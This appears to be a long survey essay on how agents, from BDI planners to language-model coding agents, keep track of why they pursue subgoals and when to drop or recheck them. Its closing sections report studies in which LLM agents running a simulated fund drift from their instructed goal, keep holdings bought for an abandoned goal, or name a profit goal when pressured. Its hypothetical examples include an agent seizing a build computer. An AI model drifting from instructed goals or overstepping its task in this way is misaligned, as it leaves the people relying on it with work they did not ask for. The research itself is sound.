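The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Instrumental Rationality* separates two questions that correspond roughly to the two approaches. The first is whether an agent has reason to hold an attitude, and here philosophers discuss how reasons for ends "transmit" to the means. The second is whether the attitude fits with the agent's other attitudes. An orphaned subgoal can fit with them, because building an unnecessary mirror needn't conflict with anything else the agent believes or intends.

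### Goals whose value comes from their parents

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2001 design that treats subgoals as cached results, takes the foundations approach to goals. When the parent goal stops being desirable, or the agent stops expecting the subgoal to lead to it, the subgoal disappears or gets a different parent. In what Yudkowsky calls a cleanly causal goal system, the agent needs only top goals, decisions and beliefs. The subgoal "replace the key" is then just the belief that replacing the key leads to something the agent wants.

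Checking a chain one link at a time can also miss a failure of the whole chain. Yudkowsky notes that C may normally lead to B, and B to A, even though C never leads to A. In the library example, replacing the key normally leads to passing the review, which normally leads to a release by Friday. But if replacing the key takes until Saturday, it can't lead to a release by Friday. An agent should therefore also check whether the subgoal still helps achieve the top goal.

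Sometimes an agent can't work out the reason for a subgoal and must rely on someone's word that the subgoal is useful. Yudkowsky allows for this in an AI that is still learning, where a programmer may say that a behaviour will turn out to be useful but that the AI is too young to understand why. In his example, the AI starts with a 10 per cent probability that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity leads to discoveries in 10,000, and the programmer affirms this in 9,000 of them. The programmer also wrongly affirms it in 9 of the other 90,000. After hearing the affirmation, the AI puts the probability at 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9 per cent.

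The figures are invented, but they show that "the programmer said so" can be a proper justification. It depends on the assumption that the programmer is reliable, which the agent can check later. An agent that receives a subgoal without an explanation could record who sent it, so that it knows whom to ask.

The best case for keeping a subgoal that looks pointless also comes from Yudkowsky. Some people always leave for the airport 30 minutes early, even when they see no reason to that day, because they can't foresee every delay and missing a flight is much worse than waiting. An agent that dropped the extra half hour whenever the roads looked clear would eventually miss a plane. The agent should record that the habit is justified by its results over many trips, so that it doesn't judge the habit by today's traffic.

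### What else a subgoal takes from its parent

A parent goal also limits how the agent should pursue a subgoal. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine someone whose only terminal goal (roughly, a top goal) is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But fetching cocoa powder is only a means to the cake, so it comes with limits that nobody has to write down, such as not melting the oven or breaking the eggs on the way to the shop, since either would keep the person from baking the cake.

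In the second example, a chef bakes the cake for a restaurant whose success is the chef's only goal. The chef works alongside other chefs and doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to save ingredients, leave counters clear and put the eggs where others can find them.

An agent that forgets what a subgoal is for also loses these limits, so forgetting can do harm even while the subgoal is fully warranted. If the coding agent remembers only "set up a mirror site", it has no reason to avoid taking over the computer that builds the library, even though doing so would delay the release.

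Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an AI needs terminal goals at all. They suggest building one with only instrumental goals, so that it avoids getting in other agents' way and keeps its actions easy to understand. This is close to a coherence theory of goals, since each goal's acceptability would depend on how it fits with the others. Under the warrant condition, none of the AI's goals would be warranted, because no chain would end in a top goal.

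Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef has reason to help the other chefs, because they share a goal, but might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope to prevent this by having the AI protect resources that are useful for almost any goal. They propose ways to study the idea but have not tested it.

### Working out intentions again instead of storing reasons

An agent could also do without recorded reasons by choosing its intentions afresh whenever something changes. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, extend AGM in this way. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Their agent has a value for each set of desires and a cost for each set of actions, and its intentions must maximise

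benefit = value of the desires achieved − cost of the actions.

If several sets of intentions are equally good, the agent takes the one that has most in common with its old set.

In their example, the agent is in Paris and wants to visit a colleague in London, avoid going hungry and have a good meal. It plans to take a taxi to the airport so that it arrives early enough to have a good meal there. The table shows the agent's best intentions at the start and after each of two separate pieces of news.

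| News | Best intentions | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | taxi, meal at the airport, flight | 1,100 − 590 = 510 |
| The colleague offers a fine dinner in London | bus, takeaway food, flight | 1,100 − 540 = 560 |
| The colleague has left London | eat at home | 35 − 20 = 15 |

The dinner invitation removes the reason for the taxi, and the agent switches to the bus without having recorded why it wanted a taxi. If the colleague has left, the flight and the journey to the airport both drop out of the plan. In this theory, the agent drops pointless intentions because they have a cost. An intention that cost nothing would stay even without a reason, since keeping it would leave the benefit unchanged and make the new set more like the old one. Beliefs and subgoals therefore differ here in whether keeping them has a cost.

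This approach can require a lot of computation. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of intentions is the best available is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their basic algorithm tries every combination of the agent's methods for achieving things. The Paris example has eight methods and therefore 256 combinations, but 40 methods would give more than a trillion. The analysis also understates the computation needed, because it counts each change of belief as a single step. A truth maintenance system has an easier task, because it only finds what has lost its support and doesn't look for the best replacement.

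Grant and colleagues also consider instructions that the agent has no reason of its own to follow. In their example, a boss tells the agent to phone a customer and arrange a meeting, which serves none of the agent's desires. One of their rules makes the call rational by adding the meeting as a new desire worth 1,100, as much as all the old desires together. If the boss then wins the customer's business without a meeting, the agent will still want one, because the boss's subgoal has become the agent's top goal. Yudkowsky's design rules this out by requiring programmers never to give an AI one of their own subgoals as a top goal, and instead to copy the links that lead up to it.

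### Intentions that rest on assumptions

Other theories of intention revision start from a proposal that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham made in 2009. A planner stores its beliefs in one database and its intended actions, with their times, in another. van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, list his three conditions for the two to fit together:

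1. If one action comes immediately after another, the effects of the first must not rule out the preconditions of the second.
2. An agent that intends an action can't believe that the action's preconditions will be false.
3. An agent that intends an action believes that its effects will come about.

The second condition lets the agent plan on assumptions. It may intend to pass the review before it knows it will have a secure key, as long as it doesn't believe it won't have one. Van Zee and Doder show that checking each action separately isn't enough. If a researcher can afford a workshop or a conference but not both, each trip passes the check by itself. Their version therefore checks the preconditions of the whole sequence of actions.

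van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, distinguish strong beliefs, which don't depend on what the agent intends, from weak beliefs, which do. A household robot named Bobby weakly believes that it will have food this afternoon because it intends to go shopping. If it learns that it has no money, it drops the shopping trip. The weak belief goes too, and so may the plan to cook. The database stores only strong beliefs and intentions and derives the weak beliefs from them, so a weak belief can't outlast the intention behind it.

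Bobby also plans a dinner on the assumption that friends are coming, and van Zee and colleagues say that it should drop the plan if it learns that they aren't. Their formal condition gives this result only if "friends are coming" is a precondition. The condition is that the agent can carry out all its intended actions together, and Bobby can cook whether or not anyone comes. The theory doesn't separately represent the purpose of those actions. Under the same condition, the coding agent could keep S3 after losing both reasons for it, because it could still set up a mirror. A designer can fix this by adding "the release needs a mirror" to the preconditions, but that amounts to storing the reason.

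Coherence can also commit an agent to something it has good reason to avoid. In another of their examples, Bobby can't afford both food and cleaning equipment. If he can buy both only by robbing a bank in between, his intentions to buy them are coherent and together can entail the robbery.

*Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to several agents. Each group of agents, including each agent alone, can have its own intention. A system of intentions is weakly coherent if some joint course of action fulfils all of them. It is strongly coherent if each group can also secure its own intention whatever the others do. Suppose Alice intends to write a proof, and Bob intends to write the introduction and then discuss the paper. Their intentions are weakly coherent but not strongly coherent, because Bob can't discuss the paper until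 Alice has written the proof.

New instructions may allow several equally good ways to revise intentions. If two agents each intend to do a job and then learn that exactly one of them must do it, either could withdraw. Motamed and colleagues let the revision return both options. A designer can also rank the groups, for instance so that a core team's intentions change only as a last resort. This ranking is a kind of entrenchment order for intentions, and as with Gärdenfors's order, something has to determine it.

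The theory records who holds each intention, but not which intentions serve which others. If Alice and Bob give up the joint paper, Alice's intention to write the proof conflicts with nothing. One of the revision methods that Motamed and colleagues construct keeps old intentions for as long as possible and for as many groups as possible. Under that method, Alice would still intend to write the proof after the paper was abandoned.

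## When to recheck: commitment, reconsideration and the cost of checking

If Alice had recorded that her proof was for the joint paper, she could have stopped writing the proof when she and Bob gave up on the paper. But a record only helps an agent that consults it, and consulting it takes time away from the task, so an agent also needs a policy for when to recheck its reasons.

As the philosopher Michael Bratman argued, plans save an agent time only if the agent tends not to reconsider them. It must still reconsider them sometimes, because it made them without knowing everything that would happen.

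### Filtering what gets reconsidered

Bratman and colleagues proposed a design that balances these demands. One component of the agent suggests ways to carry out its existing plans, and another suggests options in response to changes in the environment. All suggestions pass through a filter. The agent considers only the options that are compatible with its plans, unless another option meets one of the conditions for overriding the filter. In that case, the agent compares the option with the action it had intended, and may still keep its plan.

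The filter saves time only if it takes much less computation than a full comparison, so it will sometimes make the wrong choice. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot called Rosie that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty display, assumes the picture tube has burned out, and brings a new one. The table shows six things that might happen next. Rosie is cautious if it reconsiders when a conflicting option appears, and bold if it doesn't.

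| What Rosie finds | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | cautious | turns it up, which saves a tube; caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | cautious | repairs it, but the small gain isn't worth the time spent deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | cautious | replaces it as planned, so the time spent deciding was wasted |
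| A different spare tube, worse than Rosie's | bold | uses its own tube; boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | bold | misses a small gain |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would delay important work | bold | uses its own tube; boldness pays |

According to Bratman and colleagues, no design can get every such case right. A more sensitive override misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time on deliberation. They suggest that an agent might adjust the sensitivity if it notices that it wastes time or misses opportunities too often.

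A stored reason would give the override something specific to respond to. Rosie is replacing the tube because it believes the tube has burned out, and only the first discovery contradicts that. An override that responded only to this reason would choose correctly in five of the six cases, missing only the small gain from the better spare. In the library example, the agent can likewise tell from the reason for S2 that news about the leak matters and that news about a slightly faster way to generate keys probably doesn't. Bratman and colleagues left this part of the design open, listing the monitoring of plans "in light of changes in belief" among the procedures the design still needed.

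### Goals held relative to a reason

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made the reason part of the commitment itself. They describe how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. An agent has a persistent goal p relative to a reason q if:

1. it believes that p is not yet true;
2. it wants p to become true;
3. it will go on wanting this at least until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q is false.

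An agent can drop a goal once it has achieved it, considers it impossible, or rejects the reason for it. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent fanatically committed if it can drop a goal only in the first two cases.

For S2, p is "the project has a new signing key". A fanatically committed agent would keep trying to replace the key even after learning that the old one never leaked, because the project still lacks a new key and could still get one. The agent can stop if it holds S2 relative to the reason "S1 is still a goal, and the old key leaked". Both parts of the reason are necessary. If it mentioned only the leak, the agent would remain committed to a new key even after the company cancelled the security review.

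The reason recorded for S3 needs to be that either S2 is still a goal, or T is still a goal and maintenance is due on Thursday. The discovery about the key makes the first part false but leaves the whole statement true, so the agent stays committed to the mirror.

The third condition requires the agent to believe that q is false, which is stricter than requiring it to stop believing q. Suppose the only evidence of a leak was a report, and the report turns out to be a forgery. The agent then has no grounds for thinking the key leaked, but no proof that it didn't. A truth maintenance system would label B1 "out", and S2 with it, but under Cohen and Levesque's definition the agent would stay committed to replacing the key. Staying committed may be safer for a signing key, but for something like the hosting negotiation it would usually waste effort.

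The definition forbids the agent to drop S2 too early. It also permits the agent to drop S2 after rejecting the reason for it, but does not require this. To prevent orphaned subgoals, a designer has to add a rule that the agent drops or reconsiders a goal when its reason fails.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) extends the theory to teams, whose members must be aware of the state of the joint effort and care about it. If the coding agent had given S4 to a helper, it would have to tell the helper when the mirror was no longer needed.

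### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

Cohen and Levesque's conditions depend on what the agent believes, so they don't determine how often it should look for changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied that question in 1991 with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had built to test the design with the filter. The agent moves around a grid and scores points by reaching holes, rather than by pushing tiles into them as in the original. Holes appear and disappear at random, so a plan can become pointless while the agent is carrying it out.

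Kinny and Georgeff compared a cautious agent that reconsidered its plan at every clock tick, one that reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold agent that finished each plan before making another. They varied how fast the world changed and how long it took to make a plan. The bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds because it didn't spend time reconsidering plans that were still good, but the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast. Because the cautious agent plans so often, the longer each plan takes to make, the faster the world has to change before caution is the better strategy.

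Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accepts these results but considers time-based policies too coarse, because whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, which the clock doesn't show. Pollack and Ringuette's agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth more points than its current target by some margin. Cariani objects that this rule works only for tasks like Tileworld, and not even for all of those. If the agent needs a certain total as soon as possible, a small hole nearby may be enough to reach that total, but the rule would ignore the hole.

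A more general rule would compare how desirable the two options are overall, but the filter would then save no time, because making that comparison is the job of deliberation. Cariani also considers a rule from Martijn Schut and colleagues, who treat reconsideration as reasoning about whether to reason. Their agent divides its average distance from all locations by the number of new holes, and reconsiders if its current target is farther away than the result. With an average distance of eight steps and two new holes, the result is four, so the agent would reconsider a target six steps away. Cariani replies that this is only a rough test of the environment and ignores how valuable or close the new holes are.

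Cariani's own proposal uses the separate factors that make an option desirable, such as a hole's value and its distance. The agent knows some of these at almost no cost. It should reconsider when a new option beats the current one on at least one such factor by more than a threshold:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ.

Each factor i has its own threshold τᵢ, and the agent compares only options that answer the same question, such as which hole to fill next. Cariani has not tested the proposal and calls for simulations that compare it with the alternatives.

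The proposal would suit the choice of a host for the mirror, because the agent can easily compare prices. It works less well for a subgoal that has lost its reason, because there may be no new option. When the agent learns that its key never leaked, the alternative to replacing the key is to leave it alone. That was always quicker, so a threshold on working time would have triggered reconsideration from the start. The agent needs a factor that is easy to check and that changes when it makes the discovery, such as whether the recorded reason still holds.

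### How often to check

If nothing notifies the agent of changes, it has to check its reasons on a schedule. A simple model gives the best interval between checks. Let c be the loss from each check, r the average number of times per hour that a reason fails, and L the loss per hour while the agent pursues a subgoal whose reason has failed.

An agent that checks every t hours pays c/t per hour for checking. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checks, so on average the agent continues for t/2 hours before it finds out. Each failure therefore costs Lt/2, or rLt/2 per hour. The total hourly cost is

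c/t + rLt/2.

The derivative with respect to t is −c/t² + rL/2. Setting it to zero gives

t = √(2c/(rL)).

Suppose a check costs $1, a reason fails once in 100 hours on average (r = 0.01), and a pointless subgoal wastes $8 an hour. The best interval between checks is then √(2/0.08), or 5 hours.

| Hours between checks | Checking, per hour | Expected loss, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.04 | $1.04 |
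| 2.5 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 5 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| 20 | $0.05 | $0.80 | $0.85 |

The estimates don't have to be precise. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total by only 25 per cent. Because of the square root, a reason that fails four times as often needs checking only twice as often.

The model assumes that failures are equally likely at all times and rare enough that two seldom fall in the same interval. It also assumes that a check always detects a failure if one has occurred, and that the agent can then drop the subgoal at no further cost.

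Another assumption is that the work goes on for many intervals. If a subgoal has H hours left, the best time for a single check is halfway through. The probability that the reason has failed by then is about rH/2, and stopping saves LH/2, so the check saves about rLH²/4 on average. With the figures above, this exceeds $1 only if H is more than about seven hours. If less time is left, the agent should finish without checking.

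Finally, the model assumes that the loss builds up steadily, which is wrong if a single action causes most of it. Revoking the old signing key, for example, might stop users from verifying copies they have already downloaded. The agent should recheck B1 immediately before that step, however recently it last checked.

### Checks triggered by events

Scheduled checks use up time even when nothing has changed. The agent could instead recheck a reason when it receives news about one of its conditions. If e relevant messages arrive per hour and each prompts a check, checking costs ec per hour. The best schedule costs √(2crL) per hour, or $0.40 in the example. If every failure comes with a message, triggered checks are cheaper in the example when relevant messages arrive less than once every two and a half hours.

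The agent can tell which messages are relevant to a subgoal only if it has stored the reason for that subgoal. Otherwise, it would have to recheck every subgoal after every message or guess. Planners that monitor the reasons for their steps depend on the same kind of record.

Triggered checks miss any failure that nobody reports, and they never reach a subgoal that had no reason to begin with. An agent can combine them with scheduled checks. If messages report three-quarters of all failures, the schedule only has to catch the remaining quarter, so r falls to 0.0025 and the best interval doubles to 10 hours. The scheduled checks then cost $0.20 an hour, plus the cost of checking after messages.

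### Choosing which conditions to monitor

The interval formula treats each reason separately and does not account for the agent's progress through its plan. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier works out which of a plan's conditions are worth monitoring at each step.

In Boutilier's example, a traveller is going from A to C by way of B, and the road from B to C may be blocked. Checking the road on arrival at B is worth

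probability of a blockage × (value of the best detour from B − value of running into the blockage and then recovering).

If a blockage has a probability of 0.1 and the detour would save an hour, the check is worth six minutes. Whether the traveller should also check at A depends on how much better a detour from A would be than one from B. If they would be about equally good, early news has little value, and the road may clear in the meantime.

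The calculation gets much harder when several conditions can fail and the reports may be wrong. Boutilier first treated the whole plan as one decision problem. One three-step plan took 2.7 hours to solve, and Boutilier stopped the program after more than 21 hours on another.

The approximation solves a small problem for each condition, as if no other condition could fail. The agent monitors the conditions that these solutions select, and abandons the plan if any solution recommends it. For the three-step plan, the approximation took less than six seconds. On average, the resulting decisions were worth 5 per cent less than the best ones, and in the worst case 17 per cent less. All were optimal when every condition was at least 90 per cent likely to hold. Applying the approximation to a 400-step plan took about four hours.

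Treating conditions separately can make an agent too optimistic, because each of five conditions may be likely enough on its own to justify continuing even though the plan as a whole will probably fail. A second version therefore accounts for possible later failures by lowering the value of continuing. On a five-step plan, it improved decisions by nearly 11 per cent on average when each condition was roughly 80 to 90 per cent likely to hold.

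Boutilier's method checks whether a step will be possible, but replacing a key can remain possible long after the reason for it has gone. The same calculation also works for reasons. Suppose the agent has learned that the key never leaked, so only Thursday's maintenance justifies the mirror. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the company has cancelled the maintenance, and the mirror needs eight more hours of work, a reliable answer from the company would save 48 minutes of work on average, so it is worth spending up to that long to get one. It is hard to estimate how likely each reason is to fail, how reliable the reports are and what the agent would gain by stopping.

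### Leaving some reasons unchecked

When a condition changes, a truth maintenance system updates everything that depends on it. Doyle and Wellman argued that in a very large plan this can take more effort than it saves. The system they proposed records reasons but passes changes along only when the planner requests it. The planner can limit an update to one part of the plan or extend it to neighbouring parts. One part can also recheck the support for another part's result just before using it, and only if acting on an unsupported result would be risky enough to justify the check.

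In their example, a manufacturer ships parts from San Diego to Los Angeles and then flies them to Detroit. When San Diego expects a delay, the planner sends similar parts from San Francisco instead. The staff in Los Angeles don't need to know, as long as the right shipping orders arrive with the parts. If the origin changed several times, telling them about each change would make them revise their plans unnecessarily.

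The hosting company might likewise cancel Thursday's maintenance, reinstate it and cancel it again. The agent needn't stop and restart the negotiation each time, but it should recheck the reasons for the mirror before it signs a contract. Under this policy, S4 may be orphaned for a while, which is acceptable if the negotiation takes little effort but not if it occupies the agent for days.

Doyle and Wellman also note that many commercial tools for building expert systems included a reason maintenance system, but programmers often left it unused because they had to report every inference to it. The proposed system therefore accepts incomplete and even incorrect reasons, treating them as information it may ignore. *Toward Rational Planning and Replanning* (Doyle, 1996) describes a later version in which possible updates compete for computing time in an artificial market.

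### Keeping a plan the agent would no longer choose

Once a check reveals a problem, the agent can repair its plan, make a new one or abandon the goal. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when each is best. Let n be the number of actions left in the plan and d the share of them that the damage affects, including later actions that depend on the broken ones. The payoffs are:

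- repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σnδ_R(d)
- replan: V − c_P − σnδ_P
- abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available, and W is the value of the best alternative to pursuing the goal. Repairing the plan costs c_R(d), and replanning costs c_P. A repaired plan is worse than a new one by Δ(d), but repairing changes a share δ_R(d) of the actions, which is smaller than the share δ_P that replanning changes. The stability price σ is the loss each changed action causes to the people and other agents who rely on the plan.

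Repair becomes less attractive as d increases, so there is normally a threshold above which the agent should replan or abandon the goal. Plans in which each step depends on the one before reach that threshold sooner. One broken action affects an average of 15.5 actions, counting itself, in a single chain of 30, compared with 5.5 in three separate chains of ten.

Even if a new plan would be better apart from the disruption to others, the agent should keep the repaired one when

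σ ≥ (Δ(d) + c_R(d) − c_P) / (n(δ_P − δ_R(d))).

With Tewari's illustrative figures for a plan of 30 actions, half of them affected, repair costs 2.6 and makes the plan worse by 2.8, while replanning costs 3, so repair is worse by 2.4 overall. But repair changes about 4 actions and replanning changes 24. With about 20 fewer actions changed, the agent should still repair if each changed action costs others at least 0.12.

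Bratman's case for stable plans relied on the time and effort that deliberation takes, and language models are reducing the time and effort needed to make new plans. In Tewari's model, if planning took no time or effort, the only reason to keep an old plan would be that others depend on it. An agent whose designer set σ to zero would make a new plan after almost every disturbance.

An agent may also be right not to revise a plan. In a second model, the plan gradually stops matching the world, and the cost of continuing rises. If revisions had no cost, revising would always be at least as good as continuing. But if every revision has some minimum cost, and the goal was worth pursuing to begin with, the agent should tolerate a small mismatch, even though it wouldn't choose the same plan if it were starting again. Tewari solved this model for 59 random sets of figures, and in every case the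 best policy was to revise only when the mismatch passed a threshold. Each repair also adds to what Tewari calls patch debt, which makes the next repair less attractive until starting again is better.

Neither argument justifies keeping a subgoal that has lost its last reason, because both apply only if completing the plan is still worth something. Losing that reason lowers V, and once V is no greater than W, under the first model the agent should abandon the goal, even if the plan for it would still work.

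The case is different if other people rely on the result. Suppose another team is already using the mirror for its own downloads when the maintenance is cancelled. Tewari's model has no stability penalty for abandoning a goal, so it would omit the disruption to that team unless the designer had allowed for it in W. The agent should ask whether serving the other team is now one of its goals. If so, the mirror has a new justification, which the agent should record because that team may later stop using the mirror.

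## How language-model agents lose track of why they pursue a subgoal

The coding agent needs somewhere to record that another team now relies on the mirror. For an agent built on a language model, the scaffold provides that place. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, task lists and a loop in which to act. At each step the model reads only its context, which is the text the scaffold gives it.

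An agent can therefore lose track of the reason for a subgoal in three ways. It may never have stored the reason, it may have stored it outside the current context, or the model may fail to act on a reason that is in the context. Adding a field for reasons to the task list would help in the first case, and better retrieval would help in the second, but neither would help in the third.

### What task lists leave out

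The simplest scaffolds keep subgoals as ordinary text in the model's context. For example, the model might write that it will replace the signing key because the old one leaked. This records the reason but doesn't link it to the report of the leak. If the report proves false, the model has to notice by itself that the subgoal depended on it.

Task lists make subgoals easier to find but usually omit the reasons for them. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the planning tool update_plan gives each step a text and a status, according to *Codex.Events.TurnPlanUpdated* in the documentation of codex_sdk, a third-party library. An update can include an explanation, but only for the plan as a whole. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that display their work, gives each step a description, a priority and a status. The agent sends the complete list at every update,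 and the new list replaces the old one. If the coding agent dropped S2, the step would disappear from the list, which has no field for the reason.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can store a graph of tasks. captain-hook's *tasks*, which documents a library for reading the stored tasks, lists the fields of each one: an identifier, a subject, a description, a status, an owner, the tasks that block it and the tasks it blocks. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older tool rewrote the whole list at each call, while the newer ones create and update tasks one at a time, and every new task and change of status appears as a tool call. A developer can therefore log when the agent adopted a subgoal, but the log won't show why unless the agent wrote the reason into the task.

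The blocking links resemble a planner's causal links and would serve some of the same functions in the library example. S3 blocks S2 because the agent can replace the key only while a mirror is running. After deleting S2, the agent could notice that S3 no longer blocks that task. But a blocking link records only the order of tasks, not their purpose. Two tasks may have to run one after the other just because they edit the same file. There is also no field for the beliefs about the leak and the maintenance. The agent could put them in the description, but the scaffold wouldn't react when one proved false.

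| System | Stored for each step | Stored for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's task tools | subject, description, status, owner, blocking links | the session it belongs to |
| Codex | text, status | optional explanation |
| Agent Client Protocol | description, priority, status | identifier |
| codewhale-tui, a smaller coding agent | text, status | optional objective, context summary and explanation |

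An objective for the whole plan lets an agent compare each step with the top goal, but it doesn't record which belief makes the step useful.

Both companies have also been moving away from written lists. Anthropic's *追蹤待辦事項*, the Chinese version of its page on tracking to-do items, describes task tools that are available by default only on older models, up to Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Newer models can keep track of multi-step work without a written list. *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) describes a similar change in Codex. The agents may finish their tasks just as well, but their subgoals are again scattered through running text, where they are harder for a person or program to check.

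Fan and Lan argue that a task field counts as a commitment only if the software running the agent also records why the commitment remains active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. They propose a record of the goal, its rationale, the plan, the conditions for continuing and the triggers for reconsidering, which a component outside the model would enforce. They found parts of this design in systems available by July 2026, but no system that combined them in a portable form. They haven't tested the proposal, and they list ways it could fail, including commitments that go stale and agents that switch back and forth.

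### When the reason is stored but out of view

When a long task produces too much text for the context window, scaffolds replace the earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. Codex sends a summary of the plan with the compaction request, so the plan's steps have a good chance of being kept. The reason for a step is kept only if the compaction summary happens to include it.

Other scaffolds store memories outside the context and retrieve those that seem relevant. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that an old memory no longer holds. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The later message doesn't contradict the earlier one, but an assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes.

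The benchmark has 400 such conflicts, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In half of them, the new message is about the same attribute as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the new message changes a different attribute on which the old belief depended, as the broken leg does. The second kind is closer to a failed justification, because the model has to follow an unstated link.

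For each conflict, the model gets three separate requests. The table gives examples, with the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, on each type.

| Request | Same attribute | Linked attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| As the user cycles daily, plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% |
| Suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2 per cent. The low scores in the middle row matter for agents with task lists, because an item such as "negotiate hosting for the mirror" also presupposes that a mirror is needed. When asked directly, a model may correctly answer that the maintenance has been cancelled, yet still carry out the item.

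Models without a memory system had both the old and the new message in their context, so their errors weren't failures of retrieval. For LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, Chao and colleagues separated failures to retrieve the new message from failures to use it. LightMem retrieved the new message in 77.5 per cent of cases for the first two types of request and 67.8 per cent for the third. Even when it retrieved the message, it failed on 56 per cent of the direct questions, 99 per cent of the requests with a false premise and 79 per cent of the everyday requests. Combining these figures with its overall accuracy shows that it had retrieved the new message in 63 to 77 per cent of its failures, depending on the type of request, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented most of them.

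LightMem could also have corrected its records earlier, when a new message arrived. Its search for related memories found the outdated one in 60.5 per cent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 per cent of those memories for an update. Memory systems such as *PACMI* (2026) instead pass a change in one memory on to the memories that depend on it.

Some of the benchmark's conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model should infer that the user no longer lives there. But the user could be on holiday, so a model that doesn't revise its belief may just be cautious.

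### When a temporary goal has served its purpose

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a temporary goal and tested whether they dropped it when they were supposed to. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund. Its main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund managed $5 billion. The researchers explained in the prompt that a fund of that size could take part in large environmental investments. They also instructed the agent to switch goals as soon as the fund reached the threshold, and to sell its high-emission stocks.

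The agent had to check the fund's size itself. The experimenters set the switch in advance to come after 2 to 64 simulated quarters, then followed the agent for ten more. They scored drift in two ways. The first score compares the agent's purchases with those of a baseline agent that never had a temporary goal. If the baseline agent spends 80 per cent of its budget on low-emission stocks and the tested agent spends 60 per cent, the tested agent scores 0.2. The second score compares how much high-emission stock each agent still holds at the end.

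All four models, which date from 2024, drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a drift score of zero for purchases in all 240 runs and only slight drift in its holdings. Drift was generally larger in holdings than in purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones the longer the temporary phase lasted.

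At the end of each run, the experimenters asked the agent to state its goal. Agents that had drifted usually described a mixture of the two goals, but GPT-4o mini sometimes named only profit, so the temporary goal had become its main one. When the experimenters also sent messages arguing for profit, GPT-4o mini named a goal in line with profit in a large majority of runs, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes did too.

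To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced parts of the agents' histories. When they replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agents' own replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

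The reason was visible to the agents throughout these runs, so storing it wouldn't have been enough for the weaker models. But every group of agents was given the reason, so the experiment can't show whether stating it helped. The prompt also gave an explicit rule for switching, so an agent could pass by following the rule without working out that further profit no longer served the main goal.

### Taking over another agent's habits

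*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time profit was the main goal and low emissions the temporary one. After 32 quarters of the temporary goal, the models consistently recognised that they should switch to the main goal. Most drifted little afterwards, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had trouble following the main goal.

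The results were worse when a newer model took over from an older one. GPT-4o-mini completed the temporary phase and ten more quarters, then a newer model continued from GPT-4o-mini's full history. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and spent their new budgets correctly, but didn't sell the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought for the temporary goal. The prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, so ambiguous instructions are an unlikely explanation.

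These agents had stopped pursuing the temporary goal but hadn't cleaned up after it, like a coding agent that stops working on the mirror but keeps paying for its server.

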